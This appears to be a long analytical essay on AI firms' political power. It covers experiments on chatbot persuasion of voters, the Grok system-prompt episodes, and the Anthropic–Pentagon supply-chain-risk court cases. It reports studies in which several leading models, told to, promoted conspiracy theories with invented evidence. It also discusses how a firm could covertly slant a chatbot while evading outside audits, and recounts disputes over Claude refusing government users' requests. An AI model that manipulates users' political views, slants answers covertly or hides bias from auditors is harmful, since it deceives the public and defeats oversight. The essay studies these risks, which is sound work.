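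Uber's victory in California shows that a company can win even when the public distrusts its industry, if enough people want to keep its service. AI firms lack that support. Social media is the closest parallel, because YouGov found that Americans rated its effect on their own lives about as poorly as AI's. Social media companies still did well in Congress, probably in part because people used Facebook every day and would have noticed if it had gone. Chatbots may also become something people use every day and would notice losing, without ever becoming popular.

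The polls also measure opinions rather than votes. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 42% of voters thought of their midterm vote as a vote against Trump and 22% as a vote for him, which limited how much other issues could affect their choice. Neither party had made AI its own issue. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 39% of adults trusted neither. Navigator Research found that 44% trusted neither side or were unsure on AI, compared with 20% on immigration and 26% on jobs and the economy. People who don't know which party they agree with on AI are not yet choosing candidates because of it.

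That can help an unpopular industry. A legislator who expects AI to decide few votes can do the firms a favour without much risk, as long as it attracts little attention. But it also means opinion could move quickly if one party took up the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults already disapproved of the president's handling of AI. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained to Ortutay and Sanders that his policy was to let the companies do whatever they wanted. Politicians were afraid to be seen attacking Uber in 2015, but by late 2026 some had more reason to worry about being seen with the heads of AI firms.

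This should affect how the firms fight. Most businesses prefer to deal with officials in private, and Culpepper and Thelen thought platforms were unusual because they sometimes wanted an open political fight, which they expected their users to help them win. An AI firm has less reason to expect that help, so it would be safer making its case to a regulator or a committee chairman than putting it to voters in a ballot measure, unless it could first persuade them that its opponents wanted to take away their chatbot.

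## Whether control of chatbots gives firms power over opinion

An AI firm that lacks public support could try to create some through its chatbot. Uber had to interrupt its riders to ask for their help, but people bring their own questions to a chatbot, including some about politics. If the answers could turn users against a bill the firm disliked, the firm might not need to be popular beforehand.

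Control of a chatbot gives a firm power over public opinion only if the chatbot can change people's minds and the firm can decide which way it pushes them. The firm must also be able to do this for its own political benefit without users, journalists or rivals noticing. There is strong experimental evidence that chatbots persuade people, and good evidence that firms can shape what their models say. It is much less clear that a firm could use that control in secret.

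### What Facebook and X could do to their users

On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed millions of Americans a reminder to vote, with photos of friends who said they had voted. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) compared these users with others who saw a message without the photos or no message, using public records to check who had voted. It estimated that the reminder brought out about 60,000 extra voters directly and another 280,000 through close friends who saw it. According to UC San Diego, where the research was based, people who saw the message without photos voted at the same rate as people who saw nothing.

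Facebook repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) found in *Social influence and political mobilization* that the messages raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points among the users they could match to voting records. They estimated 270,000 extra votes in total, two-thirds of them from friends of the people who saw the messages.

Since Facebook showed the reminders to users of both parties, the extra votes probably did little to change who won. A company that showed them only to people it expected to vote for one side could have helped that side much more. Each user sees only their own feed, so outsiders would have had trouble noticing. Nobody has shown that Facebook did this, but the 2012 experiment withheld the reminders from 1% of users, who had no obvious way to tell.

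Changing people's opinions proved harder than getting them to vote. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run with Meta on 23,377 consenting users during the 2020 campaign. For three months, the researchers cut the share of posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups in some users' feeds by about a third. Those users saw less uncivil language, but the researchers found no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes, including dislike of the other party and opinions of the candidates.

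A related experiment replaced the usual ranking of posts on Facebook and Instagram with chronological order. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics, 2023) reports that people then spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes barely changed.

Newer evidence from X makes it less certain that a feed has little power over opinion, as these results once seemed to show. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 4,965 active American users in 2023, without the company's involvement. People who switched from a chronological feed to X's algorithm became 4.7 points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as crime and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

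Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the effect, because people kept following the accounts it had led them to. This could explain the earlier results. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* points out that Meta's users had already spent years with an algorithm before researchers turned it off. But the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, reported no effect on which party people identified with.

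Platforms had some power over opinion, but it worked slowly and mostly by changing which people a user heard from, whereas a chatbot can argue with the user directly.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on this question. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which side to argue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The model's persuasion effect was the average change in stated attitude, in percentage points, compared with people who had no such conversation.

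The leading models of the time had persuasion effects of roughly 9 to 12 points. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. Hackenburg and colleagues then examined why some models and instructions were more persuasive than others.

| Change to the model or its instructions | Persuasion effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | Up 1.6 points | Rose with size among models that had the same later training |
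| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | Up 3.5 points | Down 12.5 points |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of several replies (open models only) | Up 2.3 points | Down 2.2 points |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | Up 2.3 points | 62%, against 78% with other instructions, for the newer GPT-4o |

In these experiments, giving the model personal information about the user increased its persuasive effect by less than half a point on average, though many people worry that AI will tailor its arguments to each person's weaknesses. Storytelling and appeals to moral values worked less well than a large number of factual claims. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of the claims it produced were inaccurate.

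The falsehoods do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but changed no more minds. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News that lies were not more compelling than truth (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). The false claims probably appear because a model that has to make many claims runs out of good ones.

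These results show that the training a model gets after it is built, which the firm controls, can affect its persuasiveness more than its size does. But the researchers also made a small open model, which anyone can download, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Other groups, such as political parties and foreign governments, could therefore have persuasive chatbots too. OpenAI's advantage over them is that many millions of people already choose to talk to its chatbot.

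### Voters, conspiracy theories and petitions

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots during real election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants had a short conversation with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the American experiment, before the 2024 presidential election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the effects on opposing voters were about 10 points. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

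The American figures were small compared with those for policy issues, probably because most voters already had firm opinions of Trump. They were still larger than researchers usually find for political video advertisements.

A firm that wanted to mislead its users would need a model that can argue for false claims as well as true ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue either for or against it. With the standard version of GPT-4o, arguing for the theory raised belief in it by 11.9 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.9. The difference in size between the two effects was too small to distinguish from chance.

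People also rated the model's arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted the theory. However, correcting the false claims immediately afterwards left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of promoting a conspiracy theory to 4.6 points, while arguments against it worked about as well as before.

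By 2026 models were more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours on average and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted people's attitudes by 8.3 points, and the models shifted them by 4.6 points more.

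The models won mostly by writing more. They averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model's replies to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

The same study has the best evidence so far on how long such effects last. In September 2026 the researchers asked participants about the same issues again, five to ten months after their conversations. The effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human ones had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. A firm that wanted to influence an election through single conversations would therefore have more effect shortly before the vote than several months earlier.

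Changing people's opinions also matters less to a firm than changing what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The methods that changed the most opinions were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause.

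A chatbot could therefore do more than the button in Uber's app. It could find out what a user cares about, argue that a bill threatens it, and draft an email to a senator. But if AI is mainly good at getting sympathetic people to act, a firm needs users who already sympathize with it, and AI firms seem to have far fewer of them than Uber had.

### How many votes a firm might move

A rough calculation shows how much depends on facts that nobody outside the firms knows. Suppose one firm secretly used its chatbot to favour a presidential candidate:

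Votes moved = users reached × share who discuss politics × persuasion effect × share of the effect that persists

| Input | Low | High | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users reached | 40 million | 130 million | Assumptions; the high figure is about half of American adults |
| Share who discuss politics with the chatbot | 5% | 25% | Assumptions |
| Persuasion effect | 1.5 points | 10 points | Lin and colleagues' smallest American result, and their approximate result in Canada and Poland |
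| Share that persists until election day | 14% | 40% | Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-ups after several months and after one month |
| Votes moved | 4,200 | 1.3 million | |

The low case is 40 million × 0.05 × 0.015 × 0.14, and the high case is 130 million × 0.25 × 0.10 × 0.40, which is about 300 times as large. Much of the uncertainty comes from the share of users who discuss politics, which the firms could measure from their own records. Politics made up only 6.9% of the posts the median Facebook user saw in 2020, so the low figure for chatbots may be closer to the truth.

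Facebook's reminders produced about 340,000 extra votes in 2010 and 270,000 in 2012. The high estimate for a chatbot is around four times the larger of those numbers, and the low estimate is between 1% and 2% of either. The comparison understates what a chatbot could do, because Facebook's extra voters came from both parties, while each person who switches from one candidate to the other changes the gap between them by two votes.

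On the other hand, the formula treats a one-point shift on an attitude scale as one voter in a hundred changing sides, but someone whose rating of a candidate rises from 20 to 30 will probably vote as before. The formula also assumes that everyone who discusses politics has a conversation as persuasive as one in an experiment.

Campaign experts expect persuasive effects to be much smaller outside experiments. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video advertisement's effect in a survey would carry over to YouTube. The median answer was about 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. If the median also held for chatbots, the high estimate would fall to about 180,000 votes and the low one to about 600.

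Even 180,000 votes could matter in a close election. In 2020 Joe Biden's winning margins in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin added up to about 43,000 votes. The full 1.3 million votes, spread evenly across the country, would have reversed all three results. Spread the same way, 180,000 would have fallen short in each state, though only just in Georgia. A firm that concentrated on a few states would need far fewer votes, but people would be more likely to notice a chatbot that was partisan only in those states.

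### Why laboratory effects may not carry over

Participants in these experiments were paid for their attention. Chen and colleagues instead advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms to see how many people would choose to use it. When they offered people a dollar to talk to it, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement sent the chatbot at least two messages. The researchers estimated that showing the same advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. They also estimated that video advertisements would cost more per vote but could reach many more people.

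An AI firm does not have to buy its audience in this way. This is the main reason to think it could influence opinion more than a campaign with an equally persuasive model. But its users usually don't come for political arguments. Someone who asks for help with a tax form will be annoyed to get several paragraphs on a Senate race, and may switch to another chatbot. To keep its users, a firm would mostly have to wait for political questions and slant the answers slightly, whereas the models in the experiments argued openly and at length.

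Participants may also have been easier to persuade than most people. They had volunteered for online surveys, and Chen and colleagues thought that their survey participants engaged more with the chatbot than those recruited through Meta. Costello and colleagues found that frequent AI users, the people a firm would reach most through its chatbot, were harder to persuade than other participants.

A participant in an experiment hears from one model, but a voter can ask another chatbot or hear from the other side's campaign. The corrections in the conspiracy experiments show how much a second conversation can undo, but they came immediately and told people exactly which claims had been false. Users who don't suspect that a chatbot has misled them have no reason to ask for a second opinion.

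Rivalry between campaigns might not limit AI firms' power over opinion if both sides depended on the same few suppliers. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with the public. If each side has an equally good model, their efforts could largely cancel out. But the suppliers could still favor one side by deciding which positions a model will argue for, without speaking to voters themselves.

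Experiments could also underestimate a firm's influence, because most of them tested one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, while some people talk to the same chatbot every day for months. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of many small nudges add up or whether people get used to them. If the effects add up, a fall to 1.9 points after several months would matter less, because the firm could renew the effect whenever it faded.

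### How firms steer what their models say

A firm can change a model's behaviour by training it differently or by adding instructions that users do not normally see. Training takes more effort but affects everything the model does. New instructions can take a few minutes to write, as several incidents involving xAI's chatbot Grok showed in 2025.

In February 2025, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the line. In May, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without permission, and it began to publish them. In July, xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI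 deleted posts and withdrew the instruction. Users also noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions.

These episodes show that a few words can change the politics of a widely used chatbot. They are weaker evidence that a firm can do this to its advantage, because each change embarrassed xAI and users spotted most of them quickly. A more careful company would have avoided mistakes such as having its chatbot bring up South Africa when users asked about baseball.

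The conspiracy experiments are a less obvious example of firms' control. Costello and colleagues gave four leading models the same instructions to increase people's belief in a conspiracy theory, and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro promoted the theory in 88% to 97% of conversations. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so in only 21%, and in most of the others it argued against the theory. People who talked to it ended up believing the theory less.

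Most people would approve of that choice, but a firm could use similar methods to bias a model against breaking up AI companies. The model could still argue for a break-up when asked but make a weaker case for it than against it, and few users would ask for both cases and compare them.

Models can also favor one candidate and influence voters without anyone having planned it. Potter and colleagues tested 18 models before the 2024 American election and found that all of them preferred the Democratic candidate. They then had 935 registered voters discuss the candidates with three of the models, which had no instructions to persuade anyone. The Democratic lead among those voters grew from 0.7 points to 4.6. The preference probably came from the models' training text and from the people who rated their answers during training. A firm that did want to influence an election could give the same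 innocent explanation for any bias outsiders found in its model.

### What outside audits could detect

The easiest thing for an auditor to find is a change in how a chatbot answers the same question. Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 1,000 times whether Congress should pass a certain AI bill, and half the answers are favourable. If only 40% are favourable a month later, the drop is more than four times the margin expected from chance. The auditor can put the same question to rival models to check whether the drop reflects new events or a change in that chatbot alone. These tests cost little, and a newspaper or a university could run them every week.

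Checking facts also takes less work than it used to. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate more than 466,000 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Such checks are necessary because users are bad at noticing falsehoods. In the 2026 experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and whether people felt that the persuader had made things up.

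But a model can mislead people with true statements, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. In the conspiracy experiments, when GPT-4o argued for a theory without being instructed to be truthful, the most accurate quarter of its conversations still raised belief by more than 10 points. An auditor who checked each claim in those conversations would have found little wrong. To catch this kind of slant, someone has to judge what the answer left out, and people with different politics will disagree about that.

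Targeted slant would be even harder to detect. A chatbot that remembers its users could give slanted answers only to undecided voters in one state, or only to people who had never asked it about AI policy. An auditor using new accounts would get the ordinary answers. The best remedy is probably to collect real conversations from a large and varied group of volunteers, although many people would not want to hand over their chats.

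Researchers can study social media without a platform's cooperation. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used their own software to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign. A similar tool could record what a chatbot tells different people, but it would not reveal why the chatbot says it. Published instructions, like the ones xAI began to release, help explain this only if they are complete, and they leave out whatever the firm did in training.

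Only people inside the firm could say whether a chatbot's slant was deliberate. The risk that an employee will talk protects well against a large, lasting effort, but much less against a single executive who changes a line of the chatbot's instructions for the week before a vote.

### Whether unpopularity protects the public

Americans' opinion of AI has worsened as its use has grown. This is good evidence that no AI firm has used its chatbots effectively to make itself more popular. It is weaker evidence that no firm could, because the firms may not have tried, or may have feared the consequences of being found out.

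Distrust of AI gives people some protection. Costello and colleagues found that participants who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. Campaigns that use chatbots may also annoy voters. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), a study in which people in the United States and Britain were asked to imagine a campaign's chatbot trying to change their minds, describes one penalty for using AI and another for trying to persuade.

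Disliking AI in general is not enough to keep people from being persuaded by it, however. In one of their experiments, Chen and colleagues had the same chatbot present itself to some people as an AI and to others as a human, and it was equally persuasive either way. People may be suspicious of AI companies and still accept a clear, well-informed answer about immigration or the minimum wage.

Users might react differently if the subject were the firm itself. Few people would expect a chatbot's maker to have a stake in whether illegal immigrants pay lower college fees, one of Chen and colleagues' topics, but many would see why OpenAI might care about a law on AI. A user who asks ChatGPT whether to support such a law therefore has a reason to discount the answer.

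A firm would therefore have trouble using its chatbot to make itself popular, but it would have a better chance of swaying opinion on narrower questions where its interest is hard to see. Most people have no firm view on how a state should define a "frontier developer" or which agency should receive incident reports. Few people ask a chatbot about these questions, but some who do are legislators' staff, and a modest slant in the answers could matter more to the firm than a few thousand votes for a president.

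## How national security ties AI firms to the state

The control that would let a firm slant its chatbot's answers also worries a government that uses the chatbot for its own work. An army that builds a model into its planning needs to know what the model won't do, and the developer has more control over that than the army does. In 2026 the Pentagon gave this worry as its reason for excluding Anthropic from its systems. Platform companies had also quarrelled with the American government over national security, but refusing its demands did them little harm.

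### How Apple and Google refused

In June 2013 newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), showing how the agency collected users' data from Google, Facebook, Apple and other companies. The companies had little choice. Yahoo had challenged one such order in a secret court in 2008 and lost, and the government threatened to fine it $250,000 a day if it did not comply. Once customers knew about the surveillance, though, the companies had a commercial reason to resist it, especially in Europe. Google encrypted the links between its data centres, which the NSA and its British counterpart had tapped. In 2014 Apple released phone software with encryption that Apple itself could not bypass.

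That design led to a public fight in February 2016. The FBI wanted to open an iPhone used by one of the two attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. A judge ordered Apple to write software that would switch off the phone's protections against guessing the passcode. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, refused in an open letter, and Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon supported Apple in court. But in a Pew poll that month, 51% of Americans thought Apple should unlock the phone and 38% thought it should not. Donald Trump, then a candidate for president, called for a boycott of Apple.

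The day before the main hearing, the Justice Department asked for a delay, and a week later it dropped the case because someone else had found a way into the phone. No appeals court decided whether the government could force Apple to help, and Apple faced no penalty for refusing.

In 2018, after protests by its staff, Google gave up a drone-footage contract that was part of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to identify people and objects in video. Google then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Generals complained, but other suppliers took over the work, and in 2022 the Pentagon chose Google as one of four companies for a cloud programme worth up to $9 billion. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025.

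Both companies earned almost all their money from other customers, and officials soon found someone else to do what they wanted. Anthropic was in much the same position in 2026, so this can't explain why its refusal hurt it more.

### The two limits that Anthropic kept

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which an AI system could choose and attack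 a target by itself.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its limits on the use of Claude and accept a contract term that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

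Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to an account that the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that restricts the use of a company's products in defence or federal work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was indispensable.

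Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving those that already relied on them, like the Pentagon, six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Within days the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several other agencies had cut off access to Claude.

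The Pentagon's business was a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose. The company told the court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred alarmed business customers contacted it. Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings was the larger threat, because Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic's computing power, also sell cloud services to the Pentagon. If officials had enforced the ban literally, Anthropic might have lost the data centres it runs on.

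The formal designations that Hegseth signed on 3 March were narrower than his announcement. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* records that government lawyers later told the California court that military contractors could still use Claude for their other work. The two sides were also still negotiating. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had just written a memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, emailed Amodei that they were "very close".

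### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two different laws, and each sent Anthropic to a different court. The company filed both cases on 9 March.

| | Defence procurement law (section 3252) | Federal supply chain law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
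| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in Washington |
| First ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation and the wider bans | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: the designation was unlawful | 25 September: the designation was lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

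MeriTalk reported that in April the appeals court weighed a limited financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing the Pentagon's AI purchases during a war. The decision was about timing, but it showed how much the judges would defer to the military.

Rita Lin, the judge in California, closely examined the government's case and found little evidence for it. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but by August the government had largely abandoned that claim. Anthropic cannot monitor, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

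The remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic. Lin concluded that officials distrusted the company mainly because it had criticised them in public, and that punishing it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, said in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that she had given too little weight to the practical uncertainty that arises when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology.

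The appeals court considered much the same timeline as Lin but reached the opposite conclusion on free speech. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had hired Anthropic even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. He wrote that the Pentagon took action only when Anthropic rejected a term the Pentagon considered essential. Lin had stressed that the limits caused no trouble for two years and that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement.

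Amodei refused the term and criticised it in the same statement, so the dates don't show whether the refusal or the criticism provoked the government. Other evidence favours Lin's explanation, at least for the sweeping bans of 27 February. Michael complained in his memo that Anthropic had been increasingly hostile in the press, and the government's lawyers said the Pentagon would have worried about secret changes to Claude even if Anthropic had accepted its terms. Katsas's explanation is more convincing for the narrower exclusion from Pentagon systems, because a customer may well drop a supplier that rejects an essential term, whatever the supplier tells journalists.

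Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the California decision remained in effect after Anthropic lost in Washington. So civilian agencies could buy from the company again, but the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and those its contractors run for it.

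### When influence over a model counts as a risk

The appeals court's reading of the 2018 law matters to every AI developer. The law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority gave both words their mildest meanings, taking "manipulate" to mean control skilfully and "deny" to mean decline to allow.

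Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so on this reading it manipulates Claude to deny some of its functions. The majority wrote that the definition turns on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so Anthropic's good intentions made no difference.

Anthropic's best reply was that it cannot access or change a model after delivery. The court's majority answered that the Pentagon will need new versions as AI improves, and that Anthropic shapes each one in training. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court as saying that the Pentagon could not rely on AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". A developer's normal work on its next model could therefore be a security risk, even if the developer had no secret access to the current one.

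The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relied partly on incidents in which, Judge Katsas wrote, Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into such refusals in 2025, but it was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

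The other incident concerned the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in it, and Michael wrote that the question made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation. An officer might still reasonably want more certainty that the software would not stop during a mission.

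Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a word takes its meaning from the words around it. "Manipulate" appears in the law after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she thought it covered deliberate, deceptive acts by hostile people, not an American company openly writing limits into its contract and enforcing them. A commentary in Lawfare made a similar point about the older law, and added that the government did not need extraordinary powers to stop buying from a supplier.

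Henderson also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. This seems right, because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The law requires the secretary to find that a designation is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the majority let him choose a "clean break" over a detailed review of how contractors used Claude, so those conditions may not restrain him much.

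Makers of ordinary software also control what their next version does. AI differs in degree, because a customer cannot inspect a model's training to see what it will refuse. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This opacity is a good reason for an army to choose its models carefully, but a weaker one for singling out one developer, since the government had conceded that the others' models were just as opaque.

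On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*.

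The court had not yet decided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse expected this because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What the other AI firms did

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater". Hegseth had already told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Google and xAI also worked for the military. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described all four firms' relationship with the military as intimate, using records that The Intercept had sued to obtain.

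Many people in the industry supported Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities, and four technology trade associations filed another, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But no rival developer appears under its own name in the appeals court's list of supporters, whereas Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon all openly backed Apple in 2016.

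Part of the explanation may be that AI firms compete for the government's business. Google could not have gained a customer from the order against Apple, and it might have faced a similar order about its own Android phones. In 2026 Anthropic's rivals also had reason to fear the precedent, but in the meantime they could win Anthropic's government contracts.

A supplier has little bargaining power when its customer can replace it in about seven months, as the Pentagon has nearly done with Claude. On 10 September, the Pentagon's chief technology officer confirmed that the department had moved 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Officials expected to finish the move within weeks (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

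Officials were keener to keep Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April for defensive cybersecurity work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted press reports that the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy it that spring. Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials on 17 April, seven weeks after the president had said the government would never do business with Anthropic again. Anthropic's bargaining position therefore seems to have depended on having a model that others could not yet match.

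### Chips, shares and testing

Export controls tie AI firms to the state, as military contracts do. The industry's largest companies have conflicting interests in these controls, which are one of the government's main security policies. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. This helps American AI developers by limiting which chips their Chinese rivals can buy, but it reduces chipmakers' sales. Anthropic has campaigned for tighter controls, while Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has campaigned against them. In 2025 Nvidia accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" about smuggling.

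Nvidia got much of what it wanted by dealing directly with the president. In April 2025 the administration blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier rules. The company expected to lose $5.5 billion on inventory and orders. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the administration said it would allow the sales. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from such sales, although the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in exchange for 25% of the revenue.

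Nvidia got a national security policy changed, but it had to pay for each permission, and the president could withdraw it. Google and Facebook rarely needed an American licence to offer a service abroad, so presidents had one less thing to bargain with.

The government has also become a shareholder in the chipmaker Intel. On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that the company's head, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in China. Tan went to the White House, and on 22 August Intel agreed to sell the government a stake of about 10% for $8.9 billion. The government paid mostly by converting grants it had already promised. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters.

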